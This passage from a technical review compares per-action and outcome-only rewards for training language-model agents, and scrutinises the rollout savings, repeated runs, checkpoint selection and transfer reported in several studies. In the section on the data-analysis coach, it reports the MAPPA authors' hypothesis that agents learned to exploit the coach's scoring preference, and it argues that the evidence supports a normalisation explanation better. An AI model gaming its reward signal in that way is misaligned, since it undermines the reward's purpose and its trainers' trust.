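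Part of the gain may come from better formatting. The per-turn agent followed the required format 99.9% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the outcome-only agent. Accuracy rose most, by 4.2 points, on the set of questions where the outcome-only agent followed the format least often (80.6% of the time). A format bonus could reward correct formatting without a 120-billion-parameter judge. But the delayed reward included a format bonus, and training with it gave no better average accuracy than training with the outcome reward.

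The same results suggest that per-turn rewards do not reliably help. Two other per-turn methods, StepSearch and PPR, scored 37.3% and 39.3%, both below outcome-only PPO. Per-turn rewards also did worse than outcome rewards alone when the researchers split each run into separate training examples. Agents trained this way often earned high scores for their searches but still answered wrongly, probably because an early turn no longer got credit for what it led to.

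The search penalty was also essential. Without it, a useful search always earned 0.4, and the number of turns became erratic. This length problem arises whenever training sums non-negative scores. The designers solved it here with a penalty they had to tune by hand, and tripling that penalty lowered accuracy.

The gains were much larger on Sokoban. A 3-billion-parameter model that reads images had to push one box onto a target in at most three turns, with up to three moves in each. Delayed rewards raised the success rate by 12.5 points over terminal rewards, and per-turn rewards raised it by another 14.8. The success rates are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 test puzzles and a standard error of about 4 points. Wei and colleagues don't say how many times they repeated the training.

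It is less clear what the Sokoban agent learned from. The environment gave 10 for solving the puzzle, 1 for each box on a target, 0.5 per turn for correct format, and −0.1 per step while the puzzle remained unsolved. With a single box, putting it on the target solves the puzzle, so the box bonus arrives only at the end. Until then, the agent receives only the format reward and the step penalty. The experiment is good evidence that giving such rewards promptly helps PPO, but it doesn't test whether scoring the quality of each move helps.

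### Half the rollouts, with a second model to train

iStar, the method that learns step rewards by comparing better and worse runs, has the most direct measurement of rollouts saved. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on WebShop for 200 steps, with 16 tasks per step and 8 attempts at each. The baseline was RLOO, which uses outcomes only and compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts at the same task. iStar matched RLOO's score after 105 steps. That is 13,440 rollouts where the full run has 25,600, a saving of nearly half, and close to the twofold speed-up that Pernot and Retault measured in their artificial maze. iStar went on to a higher final score, which it reached at step 165.

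The saving is measured only in rollouts. If the second language model made each step take 1.9 times as long, it would cancel the whole saving. The slowdown is probably smaller, because the second model doesn't add to the time the agent spends browsing the shop, but its size depends on how slow the environment is. The method is most useful where a rollout takes a long time compared with a training update.

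An ablation shows which parts of the method matter. Each row adds something to RLOO, and each comes from a single training run.

| Reward | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Plus the environment's own step rewards | not available | 87.5% |
| Plus learned step rewards, added to the outcome before normalising | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| Plus learned rewards for each token | 82.0% | 89.1% |
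| iStar: learned step rewards, normalised separately | 89.1% | 93.0% |

Most of iStar's gain disappears when the step rewards are combined with the outcome reward before normalisation, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' GRPO experiment. The two Sokoban results agree less well. The environment's own step rewards added only 1.6 points in the iStar study, compared with 27 for the per-turn agent above. The studies used different models, and outcome-only training already solved 85.9% of the puzzles in the iStar study but only 38.3% in the other, so extra rewards had less room to help.

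Results from a single run can be off by a few points. Averaged over three training runs, iStar succeeded on 86.5% of WebShop tasks and 91.7% of VisualSokoban puzzles, both lower than in the ablation's single run. The paper also reports two different gains over RLOO on WebShop, 12.5 points in the table above and 6.3% in the text accompanying a comparison of several training algorithms. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, also in a single run, iStar's success rate was 80.5%, compared with 71.9% for RLOO and 72.7% for GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state.

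The third test was SOTOPIA, in which the agent role-plays a social situation with a private goal and GPT-4o rates how well the agent achieved that goal, from 0 to 10. In hard scenarios, the score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to a copy of itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or 1.8% and 7.2%, but the paper wrongly reports them as "14%" and "48%".

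The standard deviations over three training runs were between 0.03 and 0.14, so the larger gain is probably real but the smaller one is hard to distinguish from chance. Both gains are differences in final score after equal training, so they don't show how many conversations iStar would save.

In OpenClaw-RL, Wang and colleagues ran a simpler ablation in two settings. A prompted judge scored each action, and they added its score to the outcome reward during training.

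| Setting | Model and judge | Rollouts | Outcome only | Outcome plus judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with tool calls | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned; judge Qwen3-4B | 64,000 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Operating a desktop | Qwen3VL-8B; judge the same model | 7,680 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Both rows hold the number of rollouts fixed, and the judge is no larger than the agent, so the gain can't come from a stronger model's knowledge. But the gains are small. The mathematics test was the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems, so a gain of 0.06 is about two problems. The desktop agent was tested on tasks it had trained on. Wang and colleagues don't report how many training runs these results come from, and they note that hosting the judge takes extra resources. Because the comparison stops at a fixed number of steps, it shows that the judge produces a better agent from the same number of rollouts,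 but not how many rollouts it would save.

### Savings in other units

AgentPRM trains a model to predict the chance of success after each action. It is known for an eightfold gain in efficiency, but that gain applies to the scoring model and doesn't measure how many runs an agent needs to learn from the scores.

CARL, which updates the policy only on actions taken in critical states, is known for reducing gradient updates by 72%. The rollouts are still needed, because training can leave an action out of the update only after the agent has taken it. How much the reduction helps depends on how much of each training step goes to updates rather than rollouts. In the AppWorld training run described below, generating rollouts was the largest part of each step early on, and reducing updates would have barely affected that part.

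### Buying more attempts instead

The strongest case against per-action rewards comes from an agent trained without them. Pu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write Python to carry out everyday tasks in apps. The model's only reward was 1 if every final test passed and 0 otherwise. Their training method, CANOPY, uses 32 attempts per task, makes one update per batch, and penalises drift from the original model.

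When it topped the leaderboard in February 2026, the agent completed 86.9% of the tasks in the normal test set and 67.6% in a harder set that includes apps it had never seen in training. Two methods that assign credit more finely had scored lower on the normal set. GVPO, which uses signals from running the code, completed 72.6% of the tasks, and SALT, which assigns credit to individual steps, completed 66.2%. Both used a larger but older model, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

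The leaderboard figures slightly overstate the gain from training because they come from a single pass in which the agent could take 100 turns, twice the training limit. With 50 turns, it completed an average of 79.5% of the normal set and 54.6% of the harder one over four passes. The untrained model completed only 32.4% and 19.7% even with 100 turns, so most of the improvement came from training.

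Pu and colleagues then retrained the agent with one setting changed at a time. The scores are for the normal test set, with the training limit.

| Change | Tasks completed | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | |
| Reward for the fraction of tests passed | 77.7% | −1.8 |
| Average the loss within each run first | 74.1% | −5.4 |
| Leave out the hardest tasks | 73.5% | −6.0 |
| No penalty for drift | 72.5% | −7.0 |
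| 8 attempts per task | 63.1% | −16.4 |
| Two updates per batch, on half of it each | 62.1% | −17.4 |

The paper calls the reward in the second row, the fraction of tests passed, "dense", but it is one number for the whole run, computed at the end. It gives partial credit for the result and none to individual actions. The ablation therefore shows that partial credit didn't help once each task had 32 attempts, but it doesn't test per-action rewards. The difference is also small enough to doubt, since each row is one training run and the four test passes alone contribute a standard error of about half a point.

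The 16.4 points gained with larger groups may have two causes. Larger groups are more likely to contain both a success and a failure, but they also gave the agent more experience. With 8 attempts per task, it trained on 64,800 rollouts, a quarter of the 259,200 in the full run. Every step already covered all 90 training tasks, so one way to separate the causes would be to train with groups of 8 for 360 steps instead of 90. Pu and colleagues say they didn't run a control of this kind and call it the most important open check on their claim.

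Outcome rewards were sufficient here, but training with them took many rollouts and a lot of compute. The agent attempted each of its 90 tasks 2,880 times, and the run processed 3.47 billion tokens over about 2,690 GPU-hours. iStar's run on WebShop used a tenth as many rollouts in total, although WebShop's tasks are much shorter.

If per-action scores let an agent with 8 attempts per task match the agent with 32, they would save 194,400 rollouts, or about 8.3 million actions at the average of 42.5 per rollout. A judge would have to score about 2.8 million actions in the other 64,800 rollouts, so each call to the judge would save three of the agent's actions, along with the time to execute them and train on them. That could well be worthwhile with a judge of about the agent's size, but it might not be with a much larger judge that reads the whole transcript every time. Nobody has run this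 comparison, and there is no evidence yet that per-action scores would recover all 16.4 points.

The AppWorld runs also show that a baseline's score depends heavily on its setup. Splitting each batch into two updates, a common practice, lowered the score by 17.4 points. Similar training runs levelled off near 47% before the team fixed faults in the software that runs the apps, and comparable recipes reached 73% to 74% afterwards. These effects are larger than most of the gains from per-action rewards in this section. When a paper reports that per-action rewards beat an outcome-only baseline by 5 or 10 points, a better-tuned baseline might have matched them.

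The same approach raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, from 31.3% to 47.9%, with 16 attempts per task and about 266,000 rollouts. In both domains a program can check the result, and Pu and colleagues limit their claim to such tasks. Without an automatic check, more attempts don't help because there is no way to tell the successes from the failures.

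### What the scoring costs

MAPPA is the only method here whose paper reports how much its scores cost. Li and colleagues estimate that a 106-step training run on mathematics takes 3,000 to 10,000 calls to the coach, costing $50 to $150 in total.

The published number of calls doesn't match their own settings. Each step covers 32 problems with two attempts at each, so the run contains 6,784 rollouts. At three to nine calls per rollout, that makes roughly 20,000 to 61,000 calls. Even one attempt per problem would make 10,176 to 30,528. The published range matches one attempt per problem and one to three calls per rollout, so the estimate may have counted the turns of one agent instead of three.

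The dollar figure fits the higher count better. The paper gives prices of $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens, so a call with 25,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs about a quarter of a cent. At that rate, 20,000 to 61,000 calls would cost $50 to $150. If there were only 3,000 to 10,000 calls, each would have to cost about 1.5 cents. That would pay for about 200,000 input tokens, far more than is needed for a coach to judge one action in a mathematics problem.

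Latency is the larger practical problem. Each call takes two to five seconds, so making 20,000 to 61,000 calls one after another would take 11 to 85 hours. The run finished in 8 to 12 hours only because the program sends many calls at once.

The run used eight H100 GPUs for a total of 64 to 96 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the GPUs cost $128 to $192, and the coach adds 40% to 80% to that. An outcome-only run with the same budget could therefore have used about 40% to 80% more rollouts, and probably even more, because its GPUs wouldn't have had to wait for the coach.

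The cost of the data-science run is harder to estimate. It had 2,688 rollouts of up to ten actions each, so up to about 27,000 calls, and it used a more capable coach, which the paper names as Gemini 2.5 Pro in one place and Gemini 3 Pro in another.

Li and colleagues don't show that MAPPA needs fewer rollouts than outcome-only training, because they report no outcome-only run. They compare their trained agents only with the same agents before training. Their claim that per-action scores are "dramatically improving sample efficiency" rests on the argument that more scores per run mean more signal. An outcome-only run would have been straightforward on the mathematics problems, which all have known answers and so can be marked without a coach. Without that run, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the coach's scores and how much came simply from training on competition problems.

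### Knowledge that comes in with the coach

Even an outcome-only run wouldn't show whether finer credit makes MAPPA's agents learn faster, because the coach is a far more capable model than the agents. In the mathematics experiments, the agents have 1.5 or 4 billion parameters, and the coach is Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the coach gives a low score to a step with a subtle counting error, the score adds mathematical knowledge that the outcome alone doesn't contain. If an agent learned faster from such scores, the cause could be either the finer credit or this added knowledge.

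A fairer test would add a third group of agents that learn to imitate text written by the coach. With the same number of calls, the coach could solve the training problems itself or rewrite the agents' weak actions. This is a demanding standard because a score from 0 to 10 carries at most about 3.5 bits, while a worked solution contains hundreds of tokens. If the imitating agents did as well as those trained on scores, scoring would be an inefficient way to use a strong model.

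Imitation wouldn't necessarily work better than scoring, though, because a coach's solutions may include situations the agent would never reach by itself, whereas scores apply to what the agent did. Li and colleagues expect that learning from corrected actions would make better use of each call but might reduce exploration.

In OpenClaw-RL, Wang and colleagues compared training an agent on scores, on written hints and on both. A judge of the same size as the agent read simulated users' replies, then scored the agent's last response, wrote a hint on how to improve it, or did both. Averaged over three kinds of user and five trials, the agent needed 14.1 sessions with scores alone, 29.7 with hints alone and 10.3 with both before it met the users' preferences from its first reply. Adding scores to hints therefore cut the number of sessions by about two thirds. However, the tasks were simple matters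 of style, such as avoiding bold text, and the judge wrote hints only when a user's reply contained a usable correction.

Wei and colleagues' search experiments have a milder form of the same problem. Their judge is 17 times the size of the agent, but its instructions leave it little room to use expertise. It checks tags, counts searches, and decides whether the results help towards an answer it already has. A rule that looks for the answer in the search results might do nearly as well. Replacing the judge with such a rule, while still rewarding the agent at each turn, would show how much the large model contributed.

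### How often did anyone repeat the training?

Reinforcement learning results vary between training runs, so a difference between two single runs is weak evidence. Only two of the five results in the table clearly come from repeated runs.

| Study | Rollouts per training run | Training runs behind the result | Outcome-only run with equal rollouts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, search with PPO | 256,000 | 5 for the learning curves | Yes for the curves; the final baseline scores come from other teams |
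| Liu and colleagues, WebShop | 25,600 | 3 for the main results, 1 for the ablation | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, tool calls | 64,000 | Not given with the result | Yes |
| Pu and colleagues, AppWorld | 259,200 | 1 | Outcome rewards only; no per-action run |
| Li and colleagues, mathematics | 6,784 | 1 | No |

Li and colleagues attempt each test problem four times, and Pu and colleagues average four passes over the test set. Both procedures measure how much one trained agent's results vary, but they can't show what a second training run would have produced. MAPPA's results come from the checkpoint with the best test score, which biases them upward, and more passes over the test set would not remove that bias.

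The faster early learning on search tasks and iStar's higher success on WebShop are the firmest results, because both come from repeated training runs and a comparison with a baseline that used the same number of rollouts. The twofold saving is less certain than the higher success rate, because it depends on where one learning curve crosses the final level of another. The 1.5-point gain in search accuracy and the 2-point gain on desktop tasks are small enough that they could disappear with a different random seed or a better-tuned baseline. All the positive results come from tasks of at most about 30 turns, most of them much shorter, although the theoretical case for per-action rewards is strongest for long runs in which few actions matter. The agent with the longest runs in the table, averaging 42.5 turns, was trained on outcomes alone.

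## Do the gains hold in more than one domain and carry over to new tasks?

Researchers have improved agents with per-action rewards in several domains, but nearly always by retraining the agents in each one. There is fair evidence that the method works in more than one domain with retraining, but much less that agents trained on some tasks also get better at different ones. A claim that the gains generalise may mean either of these, or that a scoring model stays accurate on unfamiliar work. Scoring models are far less accurate on agent runs than on mathematics.

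Li and colleagues base their conclusion that per-action supervision "generalizes across domains" on training some teams of agents for mathematics and another for data analysis. They retrained from the original models each time and report no test of a team outside its own domain.

### MAPPA on competition mathematics

The mathematics teams trained on 512 problems from the AIME competitions of 1983 to 2024. A Problem Solver drafted a solution, a Code Executor could check it by running Python, and a Verifier gave the final answer. Each agent could write up to 4,000 tokens per response, including its private reasoning. One team used Qwen3-4B models, and the other used 1.5-billion-parameter models trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues tested both teams on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME and on 32 problems from the AMC, a slightly easier competition, with four attempts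 at each problem. In an extra run with Qwen3-4B, only the Problem Solver saw the question, and each later agent saw only what the previous agent had written.

| Team | Test | Before | After | Gain in points | Extra correct attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AIME | 49.2% | 66.7% | 17.5 | 21 of 120 |
| Qwen3-4B | AMC | 78.1% | 85.9% | 7.8 | 10 of 128 |
| 1.5B | AIME | 24.2% | 29.2% | 5.0 | 6 of 120 |
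| 1.5B | AMC | 60.9% | 78.1% | 17.2 | 22 of 128 |
| Qwen3-4B, partial information | AIME | 37.5% | 43.3% | 5.8 | 7 of 120 |
| Qwen3-4B, partial information | AMC | 72.7% | 76.6% | 3.9 | 5 of 128 |

All six scores rose, but each "after" score comes from whichever checkpoint (saved version of the weights) did best on that test, so the 66.7% and the 85.9% may come from different versions of the same team.

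Choosing the best checkpoint can produce a gain by itself. Li and colleagues tested the teams every four steps, so a run of 106 steps has about 26 checkpoints. With 120 or 128 attempts, the standard error of each score is at most about 4 or 5 points. Even if training had changed nothing, the best of 26 scores would on average be about two standard errors above the true value, or as much as 7 to 9 points on these tests. Four of the six gains are about that size or smaller, but the other two, both more than 17 points, are too large to explain this way.

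Part of the large AIME gain may come from the token limit. The coach is prompted to check whether the agent stayed within the limit, and the Qwen3-4B agents learned to write shorter responses. An untrained agent that runs out of tokens before reaching an answer fails even if its reasoning was sound. C3's lead over multi-agent GRPO nearly vanished under a longer limit, so it would be worth retesting MAPPA's teams with a longer limit too. The limit can't explain all the gains, though, because the 1.5B team gained 17.2 points on the AMC while its response lengths barely changed. Li and colleagues suggest that this smaller model gained less on the AIME because it lacks the capacity for harder problems.

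If the small gains in the partial-information run are real, training still helped when agents had less information. But on the AIME, giving every agent the whole context helped more than training did. The trained team with partial information scored 43.3%, below the 49.2% that the untrained team scored with full information.

### MAPPA on data analysis

The second domain was DSBench, a benchmark with 72 modelling tasks in the style of Kaggle's data-science competitions. The Data Engineer, Modeler and Analyst trained on 64 tasks and were tested on 6 others. Four of the six were classification tasks (predicting a category) and two were regression tasks (predicting a number). A run succeeds if it ends with predictions that a program can evaluate. The results cover 24 runs, or four per task, although Li and colleagues write elsewhere that they made two per task.

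| | Before training | Epoch 11 (best) | Epoch 21 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, all tasks | 12 of 24 (50.0%) | 16 of 24 (66.7%) | 14 of 24 (58.3%) |
| Classification | 7 of 16 (43.8%) | 9 of 16 (56.2%) | 7 of 16 (43.8%) |
| Regression | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |
| Regression error (RMSE) in successful runs | 9.8% | 9.5% | 8.0% |

The reported gain of 16.7 points amounts to four more successes in 24 runs. Li and colleagues measured it at the best of about 42 checkpoints, which they chose by its score on the same six tasks. The standard error for each checkpoint can be as high as 10 points, so picking the best checkpoint could by itself account for the whole gain. The last checkpoint is a fairer guide because it wasn't chosen for its score, and it had two more successes than the model had before training.

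The paper's abstract also reports that quality metrics improved "by up to 47%". This figure is the fall in average regression error when each failed run counts as an error of 50% of the range of values. Before training, five of the eight regression runs succeeded with an average error of 7.1%, and at epoch 11 seven succeeded with an average error of 6.9%:

$$0.625 \times 7.1 + 0.375 \times 50 = 23.2, \qquad 0.875 \times 6.9 + 0.125 \times 50 = 12.3$$

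If the error of the successful runs had stayed at 7.1%, the total would still have fallen by 46%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from two more runs producing a submission rather than from better predictions.

The classification results also don't clearly show better modelling. Accuracy in successful runs rose from 69.0% to 88.9%, but the F1 score on positive cases rose only from 0.288 to 0.309. High accuracy with a low F1 score is typical of models that mostly predict the more common class. These averages also leave out failed runs, so they can change because different tasks succeeded.

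### Did the coach favour regression?

After epoch 11, success on classification fell back to its starting level, while success on regression held steady and the predictions kept improving. Li and colleagues call this specialisation and trace it to the coach, which gave regression tasks higher scores at every stage. The table compares the scores, which are on a scale of 0 to 10.

| Stage | Data Engineer | Modeler | Analyst |
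|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +1.15 | +0.51 | +1.80 |
| Epoch 11 | +1.40 | +1.06 | +1.17 |
| Epoch 21 | +1.67 | +1.02 | +0.77 |

They hypothesise that the agents learned to exploit the coach's preference. But the agents don't choose their tasks, so if every action on a regression task gets the same bonus, no action there becomes more attractive than another. The effect then cancels out over many runs, as it does with the bonus for acting early in a run.

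MAPPA normalises the returns of all 32 runs in a batch together, so actions on regression tasks tend to get positive advantages and actions on classification tasks negative ones, whatever their quality. This bias doesn't cancel within one small batch, so an update may reinforce whatever the agents happened to do on regression and discourage sound work on classification. This would explain specialisation without any exploitation. If this bias is the cause, subtracting a separate mean for each type of task should largely prevent the specialisation.

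The coach may also have been right to score regression higher. Before training, 62.5% of regression runs succeeded, against 43.8% of classification runs, so even a fair judge would have scored regression higher on average. The caps on the Analyst's score also differ, depending on ROC-AUC for classification and on the size of the error for regression, so a score of 9 may be easier to reach in one than in the other. To show bias, researchers would have to compare the coach's scores for work that someone else had judged to be of equal quality.

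The Analyst's gap also narrowed while the team was supposedly specialising, and the fall in classification was two runs out of 16, so the team may not have specialised. The rise in regression quality is better supported, since the error kept falling after epoch 11, but the evidence comes from two tasks.

The coach's average scores did not rise and fall with the team's success either. The Data Engineer averaged 5.43 before training, 5.09 at epoch 11, when most runs succeeded, and 5.60 at the end, when fewer did. The Analyst's average rose from 5.56 to 7.24 and stayed close to that. Investigating these patterns would first require knowing which of the two Gemini models named in the paper was the coach.

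### The same method in other domains

MAPPA offers encouraging but weak evidence that its method works in two domains. Each result comes from one training run, with no outcome-only run for comparison. Moving from mathematics to data analysis also required new agent roles and a new coach prompt with rules about files and caps on scores, so a good deal of human knowledge about the second domain went into the reward.

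Studies with outcome-only baselines provide stronger evidence. iStar beat outcome-only training on a shopping site and a visual puzzle, and Wei and colleagues found gains in both search and Sokoban. *On Learning to Think with Action Process Reward Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports gains in text-based games and tool calling for a method called Act-PRM. The method starts from recordings of the actions people took to complete a task, without their reasoning. The model learns to write the missing thoughts and receives a reward at each step based on how probable its thought makes the recorded action. Agents trained this way matched or beat agents that imitated complete reasoning traces. However, the paper compares Act-PRM with imitation rather than outcome rewards, and success in two kinds of environment doesn't show that skill learned in one helps in the other.

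The same method can also help in one domain and hurt in another. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025), Cheng, Li and colleagues compared an outcome reward with a plain average of the outcome and several simple process scores. The average raised success from 76.6% to 88.1% on ALFWorld's household tasks and from 21.1% to 37.9% on ScienceWorld, a simulated school laboratory. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it lowered accuracy from 59.1% to 54.9%. But the process scores for mathematics were crude. One rewarded markers such as "Step 1" and another rewarded the right answer appearing anywhere in the text, so the drop is stronger evidence against those scores than against process rewards in mathematics.

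### Agents on unfamiliar tasks

Cheng and colleagues also ran one of the clearest tests of transfer. They trained agents on four of ALFWorld's six task types and tested them on the other two, then ran a similar experiment in ScienceWorld. The table compares these agents with agents trained on every type. All the agents started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and each figure is the average of four training runs.

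| Training reward | Household, familiar types | Household, new types | Science, familiar types | Science, new types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 76.6% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Average of outcome and step scores | 88.1% | 30.5% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 48.0% | 25.8% | 4.7% |
| RLVMR | 89.1% | 56.3% | 46.9% | 26.5% |
| DERL, one learned formula | 91.0% | 65.0% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
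| DERL, new formula each round | 91.8% | 76.4% | 98.2% | 31.3% |

Adding step scores in a plain average improved results by 11.5 points on familiar household tasks but by only 0.8 on new ones. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state, gained 18.3 points on new household tasks but lost 6.2 on new science tasks. A method's results on familiar tasks are a poor guide to how well its agents will do on new ones.

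RLVMR did better than outcome rewards in all four columns of the table. In *RLVMR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) have the agent label each step, for example as planning, exploration or reflection, and use fixed rules to reward labelled steps that help solve the problem. They argue that outcome rewards alone reinforce lucky but inefficient routes to success, which leaves agents brittle. If so, rewarding general habits such as recovering from errors should also help with unfamiliar tasks, and these results are consistent with that. A larger agent, with 7 billion parameters, reached 83.6% on their hardest unseen split. Cheng and colleagues took their GiGPO and RLVMR figures from this earlier paper, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gap.

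DERL, Cheng's own method, had the best results on new tasks. A small language model proposes a formula for the reward, built from the outcome $g_1$ and the average step scores in the first, middle and last third of the run, $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$. One such formula is

$$R = g_1 + \frac{g_2\, g_3}{2} - \frac{g_4}{3}$$

If a successful six-step run has step scores of 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the averages for each third of the run are 0.5, 1 and 0, so its reward is 1.25. The program trains an agent with each proposed formula, tests the agent on validation tasks, and updates the small model to favour formulas that produced good agents.

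The formula produces one number for the whole run, and GRPO assigns every action in the run the same advantage. DERL's results therefore show that information about intermediate steps can improve transfer, but not that agents need separate credit for each action. The search also takes a lot of compute, since the version with one learned formula trained several agents in each of 16 rounds on ALFWorld. Even the best agent scored only 31.3% on new science tasks, compared with 98.2% on familiar ones.

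How far a test is from the training tasks matters more than its label. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained agents with a learned scoring model and tested them on 134 ALFWorld games described as out-of-distribution. (This method is also called AgentPRM, but it is separate from Xi and colleagues' method.) ALFWorld's standard unseen games change the objects and wording but keep the same six types of task. Cheng's outcome-only agent scored 71.1% on unseen games of this kind, but only 29.7% when the type of task was new.

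Wei and colleagues trained search agents with per-turn rewards on two sets of questions, and these agents also beat outcome-only agents on five other sets, by 0.3 to 4.2 points. But outcome rewards alone can produce transfer too. The agent trained with CANOPY, for example, had only outcome rewards and improved greatly on AppWorld's harder set, which includes unfamiliar apps. A study has to compare the two kinds of reward on the same unfamiliar tasks to show that per-action rewards lead to better transfer.

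### From one environment to another

Moving to a different environment is harder than meeting a new type of task in a familiar one. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) use "cross-domain generalisation" to mean transfer to environments with substantially different tools, states or goals. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one of four environments and tested it on the other three, with three random seeds per experiment. In their preliminary experiments, performance in unseen environments fell as performance in the training environment rose. Since they used outcome rewards, this decline is a problem with agent training in general, which per-action rewards might reduce or worsen.

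How much the agents lost depended on where they had trained:

| Training environment | Information in each state | Planning difficulty | Robustness elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | High | High | High |
| ScienceWorld | Medium | High | High |
| WebShop | High | Low | Medium |
| ALFWorld | Low | Medium | Low |

Training on Sokoban, a grid puzzle, led to better results in ScienceWorld than training on ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld is more similar to ScienceWorld on the surface, as both involve handling objects in simulated rooms. Adding small amounts of irrelevant text to the agent's observations improved robustness without changing the task. Letting the agent reason step by step during training helped preserve its other skills, even when it didn't improve results in the training environment.

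These effects complicate any claim about rewards. If one study trains with per-action rewards on Sokoban and another trains with outcome rewards on ALFWorld, the environment alone could explain why the first agent transfers better. Many of the experiments on per-action rewards use ALFWorld, the least robust training environment of the four.

Narrow training data can also make agents worse at other tasks. According to *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, training only on very hard problems, such as those in the AIME, can improve results on similar problems but severely reduce accuracy on simpler coding tasks. MAPPA's mathematics teams trained only on AIME problems, and Li and colleagues didn't report whether the agents had lost other skills. They argue that separate weights protect the agents from one another's training, but each agent could still forget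 skills that its own training leaves out.

The most direct positive evidence comes from puzzles. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper, using a program that can solve the puzzle to check every move. These agents beat outcome-only GRPO on all three games. The team then mixed this training with mathematics problems, keeping the exposure to mathematics and the number of game responses the same across the variants compared. The mixture with checked moves had the best average on general reasoning tests and the best results on ALFWorld and WebShop, neither of which was used in training.

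The rewards in that study came from solvers, so they were far more reliable than a coach's opinions. Such programs can verify particular tasks in controlled environments (*Lean4AgenticRL*, 2026). Yuan and colleagues also tried an approximate expert in place of a solver. It improved results on held-out airline and retail tasks in a customer-service benchmark, but they regard environments without reliable guidance as an open problem. Training on a single puzzle may not transfer at all. According to the Hugging Face documentation for *VPR Qwen3 4B Sudoku*, an agent trained only on Sudoku, nobody has established how it performs outside the documented environments.

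### Do scoring models stay accurate?

Whether a trained agent transfers to new tasks is a separate question from whether its scoring model does. A model that scores actions well in mathematics could still score them badly in data analysis, and an agent trained on those scores would learn the wrong things.

Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, tested scoring models outside mathematics, the domain they were trained in. Their model, ThinkPRM, writes out its reasoning before judging each step of a solution. It beat conventional scoring models trained on all the labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* by 8% on a subset of GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and by 4.5% on a subset of LiveCodeBench (programming problems). On these tests, the model that reasons first did better than conventional models that were also outside their training domain, but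 the comparison does not show that it stays as accurate as it is in mathematics. Neither test involved an agent with tools.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) covers both mathematics and agents. Its method, TIPS, trains a language model to judge a completed solution or agent run. The model writes its reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final result is correct. It gets a reward of 1 if this prediction is right and 0 otherwise, so the training data needs no step labels. The idea is that checking the steps carefully helps the model predict the result, so training should reinforce careful checking.

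Fan and colleagues trained separate scoring models on 3,200 mathematics solutions and 2,905 agent runs. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model that gained most. The mathematics score is an F1 score that combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. The agent score is the percentage of runs in which the model correctly locates the first error.

| Domain | Test | Before | After |
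|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K (primary school) | 52.1 | 89.5 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 70.1 | 87.7 |
| Mathematics | OlympiadBench | 59.5 | 83.5 |
| Mathematics | OmniMath | 59.4 | 80.0 |
| Agents | HotpotQA (search) | 60.4 | 61.2 |
| Agents | GAIA (general assistant) | 33.6 | 41.2 |
| Agents | BFCL (tool calls) | 37.2 | 43.6 |
| Agents | τ²-bench (customer service) | 43.6 | 50.4 |

On average, the score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 in mathematics but only from 43.7 to 49.1 on agent runs. The two measures differ, so the levels aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between the gains is large. Unfamiliar data can't explain it, because the agent runs used for training came from the same four benchmarks as the test, with near-duplicates removed. A scoring model trained on mathematics and applied to agent runs without retraining would presumably do no better.

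Their explanation is that valid steps are a less reliable sign of a correct result in agent runs than in mathematics. In mathematics, anyone who knows which steps are valid can nearly always tell whether the answer is right. In the failed data-science run, every line of code the Data Engineer wrote may have been valid, but the run failed because the Data Engineer left out a line. Agents also fail by gathering too little evidence or exploring in an unproductive direction, without taking any clearly wrong step.

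Fan and colleagues make this precise with a lower bound:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is how much information the scoring model's written reasoning $Z$ adds about the true step labels $Y$, beyond what the model's representation of the run, $R$, contained before it began to reason. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the result $D$ before the model reasons. The second is the binary entropy of the model's error rate $P_e$ in predicting the result, which is small when the model is usually right. The third is the uncertainty about the result that remains when the true step labels are known.

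Suppose success and failure are equally likely at first, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the model predicts the result correctly 90% of the time, the second term is 0.47. If the step labels determine the result, as they nearly do in mathematics, the last term is 0 and the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the labels. But if someone who knew the labels would still have a 20% chance of predicting the result wrongly, the last term is 0.72 and the bound falls below zero. The reasoning may still contain useful information about the steps, but good predictions of the result no longer guarantee that it does.

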